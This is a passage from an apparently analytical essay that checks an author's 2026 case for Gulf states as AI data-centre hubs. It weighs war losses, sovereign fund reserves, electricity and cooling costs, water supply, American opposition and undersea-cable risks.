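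Higher oil prices offset some of the loss, but only for countries that can still export their oil. Saudi Arabia, the UAE and Oman have export routes that avoid the strait (Arab News, *IMF identifies 6 buffers helping Gulf economies withstand oil shocks*, 2026). Kuwait, Qatar and Bahrain have no coast outside it. The Saudi route ends on the Red Sea, where the Houthis have since declared their blockade, so it is less secure than it was in the spring.

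The table shows Alexander's rough budget forecasts from March beside the International Monetary Fund's October forecasts for economic output. Output and budgets differ, but they tend to fall together where the state owns the oil. The IMF's figures for Kuwait, Qatar and Bahrain come from EconoTimes' *IMF Forecasts Double-Digit 2026 GDP Contractions in Four Oil Exporters* (2026), and the outlook for the other three countries comes from Gulf Times' *Middle East, North Africa and Pakistan GDP to contract 1.3% in 2026* (2026).

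| Country | Alexander's view of the 2026 budget, March | IMF forecast for 2026 output, October |
|---|---|---|
| Kuwait | Sizeable deficit | Down 16.7% |
| Qatar | Sizeable deficit | Down 15.6% |
| Bahrain | Sizeable deficit | Down 11.3% |
| Saudi Arabia | Deficit of about 6% of GDP expected before the war; war may add little | Recession |
| UAE | Possibly still a surplus | Recession |
| Oman | No forecast | Growth |

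He was right to worry about those three countries, but the damage has been much greater than forecast in the spring. In April, just after the ceasefire, the IMF expected the GCC to grow by 2.0% in 2026, down from 4.3% before the war, and Qatar to shrink by 8.6%, according to EnterpriseAM. The IMF's *Key Messages April 2026 Regional Economic Outlook Update* (2026) also included worse scenarios in case peace did not hold. By October, the IMF expected the GCC to shrink by 4.8% in 2026 and grow by 9.1% in 2027, as Salman (2026) reported in *From war shock to comeback*.

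If the GCC's economy shrinks by 4.8% in 2026 and grows by 9.1% in 2027, as forecast, it will be about 4% larger in 2027 than in 2025. Before the war, the IMF had expected slightly more growth than that in 2026 alone, so the region would be about a year behind the prewar forecast. According to EconoTimes, the projected recovery assumes that the Strait of Hormuz starts to reopen in March 2027 and is nearly back to normal by October, but at the end of November no agreement was in sight.

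Alexander also thought that oil might stay expensive long enough to leave some Gulf states better off, but so far forecasts have moved in the opposite direction. Arab News' *MENA fiscal deficit forecast to narrow to 4.3% in 2027* (2026) reports that the research firm BMI cut its forecast for the 2026 oil price from $88 to $84 a barrel after the June memorandum between the United States and Iran. It also reports that in August BMI raised its forecast of this year's budget deficit for the Middle East and North Africa from 5.7% to 6.2% of GDP. That average includes many countries outside the Gulf, so it is weak evidence about any one Gulf budget.

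### Are the reserves really that much larger than the losses?

Alexander's main reassurance is that the wealthier Gulf states have reserves "orders of magnitude larger than any likely revenue losses from the war", which implies at least a hundred times larger.

For the whole region, the factor is probably lower. His outflow figures imply a GCC economy of about $2.4 trillion. Before the war, the IMF expected that economy to grow 4.3% in 2026, and it now expects it to shrink 4.8%. The difference is 9.1% of GDP, or roughly $220 billion, and the funds' $5 trillion is about 23 times that. Governments would have collected only part of that output as revenue, so the ratio of reserves to lost revenue is higher. But that ratio would reach a hundred only if the six governments together had lost no more than $50 billion.

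The Gulf states' finances differ a good deal. Kuwait's economy produced around $160 billion a year before the war, and its sovereign wealth fund holds about $1 trillion. A 16.7% fall in output would be about $27 billion, which the fund could cover 37 times over. But Kuwait has no large AI programme at home, so its wealth matters more to companies that want a foreign investor than to the Gulf's prospects as an AI hub.

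Qatar has less capacity to absorb losses. A 15.6% fall in its economy of around $220 billion would be a loss of $34 billion, and its sovereign fund, QIA, holds somewhat over $500 billion, about 15 times that amount. Part of the loss will recur every year until Qatar has repaired its LNG plants.

The UAE is in the best position of the states with serious AI plans. Before the war, the IMF expected it to run budget surpluses totalling $158 billion over five years, or about $32 billion a year. Its largest fund, the Abu Dhabi Investment Authority, has around $1.2 trillion. If the war wiped out a year's surplus, that fund would still be worth about 38 times the loss.

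Alexander's conclusion is sound for these three countries, although "orders of magnitude" exaggerates. A state whose savings would cover this year's losses 15 times over can keep investing for years. He limits the claim to the wealthier states, which leaves out Bahrain. Its reserves are lower than its neighbours', and it needs to repair its public finances, according to Arab News.

Saudi Arabia is the difficult case because it has the largest target for data centres and the least spare cash to pay for them. The government expects a deficit of $50.6 billion in 2027, according to *Saudi Arabia’s Vision 2030 faces a costly war test* (Hancock, 2026). That is about 4% of GDP in an economy of roughly $1.2 trillion, less than the 6% that Alexander says was expected for 2026 before the war. The 2027 figure is only a plan, but it is consistent with his view that the war would add little to the Saudi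 deficit.

The Public Investment Fund (PIF), the sovereign wealth fund that created HUMAIN, is short of money to invest, although it has about $1 trillion in assets, or 20 times the planned deficit. Tim Callen, a former head of the IMF's mission to Saudi Arabia, told Hancock that PIF had written down the value of its investments by nearly $30 billion over 2024 and 2025. The fund sold $7 billion of bonds in May and has since borrowed about $3 billion from 25 banks. It is also considering raising cash against the future revenues of companies it owns.

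PIF is borrowing to invest, much as the American technology companies are, whereas Alexander's argument is about surplus capital. The fund therefore has to earn more on its projects than it pays in interest. The riyal is pegged to the dollar, so Saudi interest rates follow American ones, and Callen expects higher rates to push the fund towards projects with higher returns. An AI data centre may qualify if it has a paying customer from the start, but one that the fund builds in the hope of attracting customers later will be harder to justify.

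### Spending since April

Alexander wrote that no Gulf state had announced that it was cancelling an AI project at home, and that the funds were still investing abroad. Three weeks into the war, MGX confirmed that it would invest more in OpenAI. He acknowledged that states with weaker budgets might cut back later.

The funds as a group have not cut back. They committed nearly $54 billion in 108 deals in the first half of 2026, a first-half record, according to *Gulf sovereign funds defy war uncertainty with record first-half investments* (Khan, 2026). Global SWF forecasts $136 billion for the full year, which would require them to invest half as much again in the second half as in the first. That total would make 2026 their second-busiest year ever, but it would be less than 3% of their assets. They could plausibly pay for it with dividends and sales of older investments, without new oil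 money, as Alexander expected.

Qatar is the hardest test of that idea because the war has hit its income badly. Warner and Martin (2026) reported in October that QIA has kept spending while the government's revenue falls (*Qatar’s wealth fund keeps spending as war slashes government revenue*).

But an active fund doesn't necessarily help the Gulf become an AI hub. Nearly half of the Gulf funds' investment this year went to the United States, according to Martin. In July MGX raised $49 billion for one of the largest funds ever devoted to AI deals, which it can spend anywhere. Investing abroad is a sensible precaution for a region under attack, but it leaves less money for data centres at home.

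At home, the large AI projects were still going ahead in September, according to الاقتصادية's *مشروعات مراكز البيانات الخليجية تمضي قدماً رغم مخاطر الحرب* (2026), a Bloomberg report in a Saudi business newspaper. The first 200 MW in Abu Dhabi were still due this year, and HUMAIN said its plans for more than 6 GW were on schedule. Much of this information comes from the companies building the projects, which have no incentive to publicise delays. A government could also save money by delaying a ten-year programme without cancelling anything.

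AI seems well placed to compete for the money available. Karen Young, in AGSI's *Future Gulf Economic Resilience in Energy, Infrastructure, and Influence* (2026), divides the Gulf states' planned investments into those they must have and those that would be nice to have. She expects them to cut much of the second group, and puts AI and electricity in the first. The first group is long, though, and also includes gas, pipelines, oil storage, transport and manufacturing. Alexander himself expected the war to add spending on defence and on routes around the Strait of Hormuz.

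HUMAIN's finances give the best idea of how much the money can cover. On 1 November PIF completed the sale of 49% of the company to Aramco, the state oil company, which is due to put $2.6 billion into HUMAIN this year. Hancock describes the deal in the context of PIF's shortage of cash, and Callen expects more sales from one state body to another. In October 2025, four months before the first strikes, PIF and Aramco had already announced that Aramco would take a large minority stake, so the war did not cause this sale.

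HUMAIN was also looking for an initial $2.5 billion from Saudi and foreign investors for data centres in the kingdom, Al-Eqtisadiah reported in September. Adding Aramco's money and the $1.2 billion loan from January brings the total to $6.3 billion, if the investors come forward and none of the sums overlap. This would pay for 630 MW at $10 billion per GW, or 210 MW at Stargate UAE's price. Saudi Arabia's target is 6,600 MW, so HUMAIN has found, or is looking for, between 3% and 10% of the cost. Its partners will add to that, and it can borrow more once its first data centres have customers. But in early 2026 it spent $3 billion on its stake in xAI, more than Aramco is putting into HUMAIN this year.

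## Electricity, cooling and the cost of running data centres

Most of the cost of running the Gulf's data centres is electricity, and cheap and abundant energy is the third of Alexander's enablers. In November 2026 the International Energy Agency (IEA) projected that the world's data centres would use 1,000 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2030, about twice what they used in 2025, with AI facilities accounting for roughly three-quarters of the increase. Late grid connections and shortages of power equipment are holding back growth, according to Asianet Newsable's report on the projection. A country that can connect large new customers quickly therefore has an advantage.

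Alexander claims that Gulf electricity is cheap, reliable and quick to expand. The evidence is strongest for the claim about price, although the prices he quotes are not the ones a data centre would pay.

### The price of a steady supply

Most Gulf power stations burn gas, which governments have traditionally sold to them well below market prices. Alexander expects gas to stay cheap by international standards even where governments are cutting the subsidy, because it costs so little to produce. He describes the gas as domestic, but the UAE also buys a good deal from Qatar through an undersea pipeline, and Kuwait imports LNG. A state that sells gas cheaply at home also gives up what it could have earned abroad, and a government with a growing deficit may want some of that money back.

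The region's solar and wind contracts are among the cheapest in the world. In October 2025, Saudi Arabia awarded a 1.4 GW solar project at Najran for 1.1 US cents per kilowatt-hour, the second-lowest price ever for solar. In the same round, it awarded a 1.5 GW wind project at Dawadmi for 1.3 cents, the lowest price ever for wind.

A state buyer pays those prices for whatever the plants generate. A solar plant generates nothing at night, when a data centre needs almost as much power as at noon. Somebody also has to pay for batteries or gas plants to fill the gap, and for the lines that carry the power.

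PwC's *Unlocking the data centre opportunity in the Middle East* (2025) lists electricity tariffs of 5–6 cents per kWh in Saudi Arabia and the UAE, about five times the 1.1 cents at Najran, and 9–15 cents in the United States. On these figures Gulf power is between a third and two-thirds cheaper, a much smaller advantage than the Najran price would give. PwC is a consultancy promoting the region to investors, and large industrial customers in American states with cheap power, such as Texas, often pay less than 9 cents.

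Masdar, Abu Dhabi's state renewable energy company, is building a plant that combines 5.2 GW of solar panels with a 19 GWh battery, and plans to finish it in 2027. If the panels average a quarter of their maximum output over the year, they will produce about 1.3 GW, and the battery can deliver 1 GW for 19 hours. After losses, the plant should be able to supply roughly 1 GW day and night, about a fifth of its solar capacity. Masdar originally planned to use the power to make hydrogen and ammonia for export, but most of it will now go to data centres.

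Nuclear plants supply steady power without batteries. The UAE's Barakah plant, the only one in the region, has a capacity of 5.6 GW. Alexander cites an estimate that it cost about $5 million per MW, or $28 billion in all, less than a third of the cost per MW of the newest American reactor. He writes that major energy projects in the Gulf can go from conception to operation within a few years. That is true of solar farms, but Barakah's construction began in 2012 and its fourth reactor didn't enter service until 12 years later.

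### Heat and the cooling bill

Alexander acknowledges the objection that the Gulf is very hot and has little fresh water. Summer temperatures in the region can reach 50°C, and removing the computers' heat generally takes more power when the air outside is hot. Soliman explains in The National's *Experts say Middle East tech boom poses challenges for energy and water* that AI makes cooling harder because its chips produce far more heat than those used for ordinary cloud computing.

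The industry measures the overhead by power usage effectiveness (PUE), the total electricity a data centre uses divided by what its computers use. A PUE of 1.0 would mean no overhead. Alexander gives an average of about 1.8 for the Gulf and 1.54 for the world, and calls the difference around 15%, though 1.8 is about 17% higher than 1.54.

Computers drawing 100 MW would need 180 MW in total at the Gulf average and 154 MW at the world average. Over the 8,760 hours of a year, the extra 26 MW adds up to about 228 GWh. For the two electricity bills to match, the price in the Gulf would have to be lower by

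1 − 1.54/1.8 ≈ 0.14,

or 14%. PwC's figures make Gulf power at least 33% cheaper than American power, so the discount easily covers the extra cooling. It would do so even against North America's average PUE of 1.49, which raises the required discount to 17%. But against an American site that pays 7 cents and has a PUE of 1.54, a Gulf site that pays 6 cents and has a PUE of 1.8 would save nothing.

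The 1.8 figure is doubtful. Alexander attributes it to the Uptime Institute, which surveys data centre operators annually, but his footnote cites the consultancy Kearney. The survey's figure for the Middle East and Africa is 1.68 (Uptime Institute, 2025), but that average comes from only 79 responses across the two regions, so it isn't a Gulf figure either. *Uptime Institute Global Data Center Survey 2026* (Donnellan, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026) reports that the world average has since edged down to 1.52.

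Averages for existing data centres are also a poor guide to the large new ones the Gulf wants. AWS's *UAE Sustainability Fact Sheet* (2026) reports an average PUE of 1.25 for its data centres there in 2025, down from 1.36 in 2023. This is the company's own figure, but it is far below the world average. It is also below the average of 1.36, weighted towards bigger sites, in Uptime Institute's *The growing PUE advantage of larger data centers* (2026).

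| Data centres | PUE | Power needed for 100 MW of computers | Yearly bill at 6 cents per kWh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gulf average, according to Alexander | 1.80 | 180 MW | $95 million |
| Middle East and Africa, 2025, Uptime Institute | 1.68 | 168 MW | $88 million |
| World average, 2025, Uptime Institute | 1.54 | 154 MW | $81 million |
| AWS in the UAE, 2025 | 1.25 | 125 MW | $66 million |

The gap between AWS and its neighbours suggests that much of the waste comes from how operators build and run their sites. Dietrich and Donnellan (2025), in *Mapping PUE trends by data center region, age and size*, found that only 27% of sites in the Middle East and Africa had a PUE below 1.5, although about 70% were no more than ten years old. They attribute this to the heat, less sophisticated cooling and a lack of skilled staff. An experienced operator can fix the last two, and some sites in the region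 have a PUE below 1.3.

Heat will still put the Gulf at some disadvantage, because data centres in cooler places can cool with outside air for much of the year. If a new site in a cooler place reached a power usage effectiveness (total electricity divided by the electricity used for computing) of 1.15, AWS's 1.25 would mean using 9% more electricity for the same computing. Donnellan and colleagues expect construction in deserts and the subtropics to slow improvement in the world average.

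Alexander suggests building underground and using liquid cooling, which can reduce the power used for cooling by about 40%. He also points out that Singapore became a data centre hub despite its heat. But Singapore stopped approving new data centres from 2019 until early 2022 because of the electricity they consumed, so it coped with the heat but ran into the limits of its power supply.

### Why idle chips cost more than electricity

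Cheap power matters less for AI than for most industries that use a lot of electricity, because the chips are expensive. At Stargate UAE's price of $30 billion per GW, 100 MW of capacity costs $3 billion. If $2 billion of this pays for chips and other computer hardware that lasts five years, the hardware costs $400 million a year, about four times the largest electricity bill in the table.

An American site that pays 9 cents per kilowatt-hour and has the world's average PUE would spend $121 million a year on power. The Gulf site with a PUE of 1.8 would spend $95 million. It would save about $27 million (calculated before rounding), or 7% of the yearly cost of the hardware. At the prices in PwC's ranges that most favour the Gulf, 5 cents there and 15 cents in America, the saving rises to $124 million, enough to influence where a company builds.

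But each month the hardware sits idle wastes $33 million, more than the smaller annual saving. AWS's two Gulf regions have had disruptions for nine months.

*AI and Energy*, a study from the Saudi energy research centre KAPSARC (Alshehri, AlFattani et al.), also finds that electricity is not the main influence on cost. The cost of a Saudi data centre project depends most on how fully customers use it and how efficient its hardware is, and only moderately on electricity tariffs and power usage effectiveness (PUE). The study concludes that the kingdom is competitive despite its cooling needs, provided that tariffs stay stable and the data centres are busy from early on. The war makes early customers harder to find, and cheaper electricity can offset only a few months without them.

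### Water

Many data centres cool themselves by evaporating water, which takes less electricity than running chillers. An operator can therefore lower its PUE by using more water, which PUE does not count, as Donnellan and colleagues note. Liquid cooling doesn't necessarily avoid this trade-off. The liquid that carries heat away from the chips can circulate in a closed loop, but the heat still has to leave the building through either dry coolers, which use more power, or towers, which use more water.

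The Middle East Institute describes every GCC member except Oman as extremely water-scarce, and the region gets most of its water by desalinating seawater. According to CSIS's *Could Iran Disrupt the Gulf Countries’ Desalinated Water Supplies?*, desalination provides 99% of Qatar's drinking water and over 90% of Bahrain's, compared with 70% of Saudi Arabia's and 42% of the UAE's. Qatar and Bahrain use more than half of their desalinated water for industry, including data centres.

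*From Oil to AI*, a commentary summarised on the Middle East Institute's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* page, treats water scarcity as a critical constraint on the Gulf's AI plans. Growth in computing would strain water systems that are already overextended, and the war has exposed how vulnerable the infrastructure is. Alexander's account has a serious gap here, because he mentions water scarcity only as something that increases the electricity needed for cooling.

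The quantities look manageable, though. Saudi data centres could use 87.5 billion litres of water, about 4% of national water output, according to Arab News' *How Gulf states can develop data centers without straining scarce water resources* (2025). Modern desalination plants, which push seawater through membranes, need roughly 4 kWh per cubic metre. Supplying that much water over a year would take about 350 GWh, or 40 MW running continuously. This is very little compared with the 6,600 MW of data centres the country plans.

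The bigger worry about water is that it is another supply that can fail. A data centre cooled by evaporation has to reduce its work or shut down when the water stops, and governments are unlikely to put computers before households in a shortage. The Middle East Institute notes that the six Gulf states have mostly treated water scarcity as a national problem, so they have no strong regional system to help a country that loses a desalination plant.

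The National's *Gulf pours billions into water security to boost AI and industry ambitions* (2026) describes how Gulf governments are adding water capacity, partly to serve AI and industry. The UAE has coasts on both the Gulf and the Gulf of Oman, so pollution or fighting in one sea would not necessarily cut off all its water.

### Is there enough power for the plans?

At full capacity, the Abu Dhabi campus could use power equal to a quarter of the UAE's current demand, according to *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (Zanon, 2026). If the campus draws 5 GW, the country's average demand must be around 20 GW. Barakah runs nearly all the time and produces about 5 GW on average. Supplying the campus without taking power from other users would therefore require the equivalent of a second Barakah, or about five plants like Masdar's, with 26 GW of solar panels in total.

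The UAE could build enough power for the campus over a decade or more, and Masdar's plant alone should produce about enough for the first gigawatt. But most of that power doesn't exist yet, and "abundant" describes the region's fuel, land and sunshine better than its current electricity supply.

Saudi Arabia has a larger grid and a larger data-centre plan. The planned 6.6 GW of data centres would use about 58 TWh a year if they ran continuously at full power. In *Saudi Arabia’s AI race puts power infrastructure to the test*, published in December, Al-Kinani (2026) discussed the strain that the kingdom's ambitions would put on its power system.

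Annual electricity totals understate how hard it is to power data centres in the Gulf. Demand peaks in summer, when air conditioners run hardest, and falls sharply in winter. Data centres run all year, so they can't rely on capacity that is idle only in winter, and their own cooling needs the most power in the same hot weeks as everyone else's. The state therefore has to build enough plants and lines to meet the August peak.

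A January 2026 paper from the Qatar International Academy for Security Studies recommends that governments treat energy and water as firm limits on the growth of computing, according to Middle East AI News' *GCC’s AI boom faces a water and energy reckoning*. Governments would then settle energy and water supplies before approving data centres, instead of dealing with shortages afterwards.

Alexander rightly points out that in the Gulf, state-owned companies control most generation and distribution, land is easy to obtain, and large customers can sign long-term contracts at predictable prices. A Gulf government can therefore plan a power plant and a data centre together, which is much harder in the United States. Central planning can also shorten the permitting process, but the government still has to compete with the rest of the world for turbines and other scarce equipment, and wait for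 manufacturers to deliver them.

Private suppliers may provide some of the power. OGN, an oil and gas trade publication, reports that the American oil services company Halliburton is pursuing data centre projects across the Middle East through the power company VoltaGrid.

### Attacks on power and water plants

Iran and its allies have attacked data centres and the systems they depend on. In March, Bahrain's Interior Ministry said that Iranian drones had damaged one of the country's 103 desalination plants, according to Think Global Health's *Iran War Threatens Water Desalination in the Middle East*. After President Trump threatened to destroy Iran's power plants, the speaker of Iran's parliament promised to retaliate against water and energy facilities in the Gulf. By October the Houthis were firing at power infrastructure in Saudi Arabia. Iranian strikes also damaged Qatar's gas export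 plants.

CSIS notes that in the first days of the war there were also reports about Fujairah F1, a power and water plant in the UAE. Fujairah is on the UAE's second coast, on the Gulf of Oman. Water plants there are less exposed to an oil spill in the Gulf, but they are still within Iran's range.

These attacks don't appear to have caused any of the AWS outages, which began with damage at or near the company's own buildings. But the Gulf's desalination plants run on electricity that comes mainly from natural gas, as AGSI explains, so a strike on gas supplies could reduce both the power for the computers and the water that cools them. Data centres keep backup generators for short interruptions, but running a gigawatt campus on diesel for weeks would be very hard.

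Alexander counts the damage to energy plants as a loss of revenue and does not reconsider its effect on the electricity supply. His conclusion still lists "abundant and reliable energy" among the region's strengths. That was a reasonable description before the war, but reliability now depends on air defence as well as good engineering, and the public record doesn't show how much spare capacity the Gulf's grids would have after losing a large plant.

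### American opposition and the demand for computing abroad

Alexander considers the lack of public opposition to data centres another advantage for the Gulf. Households pay subsidised electricity prices that don't rise when a data centre opens nearby, because the state absorbs the extra costs. Political protest is also rare. This makes planning easier for developers, but residents may have objections that they have few ways to express.

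In the United States, people can see how data centres affect electricity prices and vote on it. Alexander cites Carnegie Mellon University research that found data centres may raise electricity prices by 8% nationally and by up to 25% where they are most concentrated. Local campaigns have blocked or delayed dozens of projects worth tens of billions of dollars, according to the research group Data Center Watch. Opposition comes from both left and right. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a national moratorium, and Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, wants to let communities refuse data centres.

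American opposition to local data centres has grown since the Baker Institute paper came out. AGSI's *The U.S. Data Center Struggle and the Gulf Offer*, from September, cites a Gallup poll in which 70% of Americans opposed AI data centres in their area. In polls by the Annenberg Public Policy Center, opposition to local data centres rose from 49% to 61% in four months. Those opposed included 54% of Republicans and nearly 70% of Democrats, so a change of government would probably not end the opposition.

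American developers also struggle to get grid connections. CSIS reports that data centres used 4.4% of US electricity in 2023, and forecasters expect that share to triple by 2028. It argues that slow permits and crowded grids are adding to the pressure to build computing capacity abroad. AGSI says new White House restrictions on foreign grid equipment could make the delays worse, since imports met 71% of American demand for large transformers in 2023.

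So far there is little sign that this has moved much American demand to the Gulf. AGSI describes Silicon Valley as exploring the idea, and Saudi Arabia and the UAE as competing for the business. The forecasts in Knight Frank's *Data Centres* (2026), from January, show how large a shift it would take:

| Working capacity | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| North America | 32,203 MW | 40,518 MW | 53,098 MW |
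| Middle East | 1,195 MW | 2,204 MW | 3,157 MW |
| World | 59,962 MW | 73,631 MW | 93,052 MW |

Knight Frank, a property consultancy, expected data centre capacity to grow by 84% in the Middle East in 2026 and by 26% in North America. But North America would add more than 8 GW and the Middle East about 1 GW. North America's share of the world total was forecast to rise from 54% in 2025 to 57% in 2027, whereas it would fall if local opposition were driving the industry abroad. These forecasts predate the war, so the Middle East has probably added less than expected.

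More of the demand for data centres may have to move later. The IEA reported in November that the projects planned in Texas and northern Virginia far exceed what the local grids can support, and that not all of them will be built. The same is true in Denmark and Finland, which have the cool air that the Gulf lacks. The Gulf could therefore still win business because it can build power plants quickly.

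American companies could also pay more for power at home. Alexander notes that President Trump announced a pledge by the largest cloud companies to keep their data centres from raising household electricity bills, which in practice means building new power plants alongside them. If this raised the price of electricity from 9 to 12 cents per kilowatt-hour, a site with 100 MW of computers and an average PUE would pay about $40 million more a year. That is a tenth of what its hardware costs, and many companies would probably pay it to keep their data centres out of range of Iranian drones.

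## Location and internet cables

Geography is the fifth of Alexander's enablers. He argues that data centres in the Gulf can respond to users in the Middle East, Africa, Central Asia and Eastern Europe faster than those in the United States or East Asia. He gives no figures for the delay between request and response, known as latency, but distance sets a minimum that is easy to calculate.

### From kilometres to milliseconds

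Light travels through optical fibre at about 200,000 km a second, so every 100 km between the user and the data centre adds about half a millisecond (ms) each way, or 1 ms to the round trip. The table applies this to straight-line distances from Dubai and from northern Virginia, where American data centres are most concentrated.

| User in | From Dubai | From Virginia | Time saved by using Dubai |
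|---|---|---|---|
| Mumbai | 1,900 km, 19 ms | 12,900 km, 129 ms | 110 ms |
| Nairobi | 3,600 km, 36 ms | 12,200 km, 122 ms | 86 ms |
| Frankfurt | 4,800 km, 48 ms | 6,500 km, 65 ms | 17 ms |

Real delays are longer, because cables bend around coastlines and network equipment adds time. Dubai's lead in Mumbai and Nairobi is large enough to remain, but its lead in Frankfurt probably isn't. Most cables from the Gulf to Europe go around the Arabian Peninsula, up the Red Sea and across Egypt and the Mediterranean, a route of at least 8,500 km, or 85 ms round trip. The Atlantic cables run much closer to a straight line, so a user in Frankfurt may well get a faster answer from Virginia.

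Virginia is also the wrong comparison for many of these users, because they have other data centres closer to them. India has its own. Warsaw is about 900 km from Frankfurt and more than 4,000 km from Dubai, so a company serving Eastern Europe would do better to rent computers in Germany. Central Asia is close to the Gulf, but the shortest route runs through Iran. The Gulf's location helps most in places with few large data centres nearby, such as East Africa, Pakistan and the Gulf itself. Even there, the gain can be small. Nairobi is about 4,500 km from Mumbai, and moving a service from Mumbai to Dubai would save a Kenyan user roughly 10 ms.

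### Which AI services need a fast connection?

Alexander's examples are live translation, guiding autonomous vehicles and rendering video games. In a game that runs at 60 frames a second, each frame lasts about 17 ms. A player in Mumbai would see the effect of pressing a button nearly eight frames late if the game ran in Virginia, and about one frame late if it ran in Dubai.

A car has to make urgent decisions, such as when to brake, with its own computers, because its connection to a data centre can drop out in a tunnel. At 100 km/h it covers 3.6 metres in 129 ms and half a metre in 19 ms, but that difference matters little for the slower decisions a data centre can help with, such as choosing a route. Live translation does benefit from a nearby data centre, since delays make conversation awkward, although the system also has to wait until it has heard enough of a sentence to translate it.

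Alexander acknowledges that training gains nothing from being near users, but he expects location to matter more as the industry shifts from training to inference. However, a lot of inference is slow. If a model takes five seconds to answer a question, running it in Dubai instead of Virginia shortens the wait in Mumbai by about 2%. Agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own, would save an even smaller share of the time. If an agent works for an hour and sends 200 messages to a company's computers in Mumbai, waiting for each reply, running it in Dubai would save 22 seconds, or 0.6% of the hour, which is less than slightly faster chips would save.

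The AWS customers who left Bahrain in March showed that many ordinary services can run from farther away. Some of their applications probably became slower, but the customers had little choice because the alternative was an outage.

Laws that keep data inside a country are a stronger reason to build locally. Aziz Aluthman Fakhroo, who runs the Qatari telecoms company Ooredoo, told Hancock (2026), in *The Gulf's AI boom is driving the race*, that such rules were keeping local demand strong despite the attacks. Fakhroo sells data centre space, so he has an interest in that being true, but the logic is sound, because a bank that must keep its records in Qatar cannot move them to Mumbai. However, Ooredoo's data centre business is aiming for only 120 MW by 2030, about 2% of the 5 GW planned for the Abu Dhabi campus. Customers bound by such laws could sustain a respectable cloud industry, but the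 campus needs users from well beyond the Gulf.

### A fifth of the world's data

Alexander claims that cables through the region carry about a fifth of the world's data, but his footnote cites only a map of submarine cables. His examples are Meta's 2Africa, Alphabet's Blue Raman and Reliance's India-Europe-Xpress. But according to Alan Mauldin, research director at the cable-tracking firm TeleGeography, all three were unfinished in March, with their completion on hold because of the trouble in the Red Sea (*Navigating Hostile Waters*, 2026).

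Other estimates vary widely. The law firm Steptoe estimates that 17% of global data traffic passes through the Bab al-Mandeb, the strait between Yemen and Africa at the southern end of the Red Sea, which is close to Alexander's figure. Cochrane (2026), in *Dallo stretto di Hormuz dipende anche internet*, gives about 30% for the route through Egypt and the Red Sea. Mauldin's own figures are far lower. He told Reuters that the Red Sea accounts for about 3% of global international demand and around 10% of traffic between regions, and that the Strait of Hormuz accounts for less than 1% of international bandwidth (The Straits Times, *Iran has detailed plans to hit Gulf undersea cables if war resumes*, 2026).

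The estimates differ partly because some measure a share of all traffic and others a share of international capacity, and partly because some confuse the two seas. The International Cable Protection Committee (ICPC), an industry body, complains in *Media Enquiries & Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) that journalists have overstated the importance of Hormuz, partly by using figures for the wider region. TeleGeography's numbers look the most reliable because measuring cable capacity is its business. If they are right, "a fifth" is several times too high.

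The distinction between the seas also gives Saudi Arabia an advantage over Abu Dhabi and Qatar, which have the other two big AI programmes. Saudi Arabia has a long coast on the main cable route between Europe and Asia, while Abu Dhabi and Qatar are on a side branch. Mauldin notes that cables on the main route come no closer to the Strait of Hormuz than about 900 miles (1,450 km).

### Two narrow seas

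The cables serving the Gulf bunch together in the Strait of Hormuz. Owners need a country's permission to lay cable in its waters, and because of long-standing difficulties with Iran, they laid all of these cables on the Omani side. The ICPC listed five active cable segments in May, TeleGeography later counted six, and an Iranian commander has spoken of seven.

ynet's *Iran-linked ships spotted hovering over subsea internet cables after threats, report says* (2026) describes Iraq, Kuwait, Bahrain and Qatar as entirely dependent on these cables for international connections. Mauldin contradicts this for the three Gulf states. All of them have land links to Saudi Arabia, and Kuwait has one to Iraq as well. But he doubts that the land links could carry all the traffic if the sea cables failed, so a cut would probably mean slow and overloaded connections instead of silence. The UAE is better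 placed because its cables mostly come ashore at Fujairah, outside the strait. Saudi Arabia gets the vast majority of its bandwidth through the Red Sea.

The Red Sea has had the worse record. In February 2024 the Houthis hit a cargo ship, the Rubymar, which damaged three cables by dragging its anchor for two weeks before it sank. Repairs took six months. Another incident, which Alexander does not mention, damaged four cables in September 2025. Three were out of service for five months, and the fourth was still out in March 2026. By comparison, repair crews fixed two cables in the Baltic within two weeks in November 2024, according to the ICPC.

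Finding and mending a cable break is routine, and the industry handles 150 to 200 faults a year. In a war zone, the long delay comes from getting a ship to the break. The crew needs a permit to enter the waters and an insurer willing to cover the ship, which is an easy target while it stays still over the fault. The company responsible for repairs in the Gulf had five ships in March, and only one of them was inside the Strait of Hormuz. Bringing in others from abroad would be difficult even with the strait open. The world has only about 22 repair ships, according to *Who Repairs the Internet in Wartime?* (Nikolich and Gallo, 2026), and several breaks at once create a queue. Even in peacetime, Vietnam took nine months to regain full service after five of its cables failed in early 2023.

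### Threats to the cables in 2026

Cochrane reported that no cable in the Strait of Hormuz had been damaged by 26 May, and Reuters' account of the Iranian threats in late October mentions no damage either. The cables have therefore fared much better in the war than AWS's data centres, but Iran has paid them growing attention. In May, Iranian officials and state-linked media floated plans to charge fees for cables under the strait and give Iranian firms control of repairs, according to Scientific American.

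By October, Iran was threatening to cut undersea cables. Two senior security officials told Reuters that Tehran had detailed plans to attack them if the United States and Israel struck Iran again. One added that Iran would try to prevent repairs, the system's weakest point. Neither explained how or where Iran would do this. Alex Vatanka, of the Middle East Institute, believes the threat is meant to deter an attack by making Gulf rulers and American executives worry about their investments and press President Trump to hold back.

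Iran may also have been preparing to attack the cables. Windward, an Israeli maritime intelligence company, told the Financial Times that at least four vessels linked to Iran had loitered over cables in the Gulf of Oman, ynet reports. One tanker, the Celestial Sea, circled above the 2Africa cable for more than four hours on 14 October and switched off its tracking system the next day. A fishing boat stayed over two other cables from 21 to 26 October. Windward thinks the ships could have been mapping the cables' routes or laying explosives.

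The evidence is suggestive at best. Three of the four vessels were tankers under US sanctions, and such ships often hide their positions to conceal oil sales. The American blockade also gave them reasons to wait in the area. Still, their location is worrying for the UAE. They were in the Gulf of Oman, and the UAE's main protection against a cut in Hormuz is that its cables land on that coast.

An attack on the cables would most hurt the services that need fast responses, which are also the ones that benefit most from the Gulf's location. A training run could continue, since the chips exchange data inside the building, and the owner could send out the finished model later. A service with users abroad would slow down or stop. If operators had to reroute its traffic over an extra 10,000 km each way, the round trip would take 100 ms longer, which is about the time a user in Mumbai saves by connecting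 to Dubai instead of Virginia.

### New cables stuck at sea

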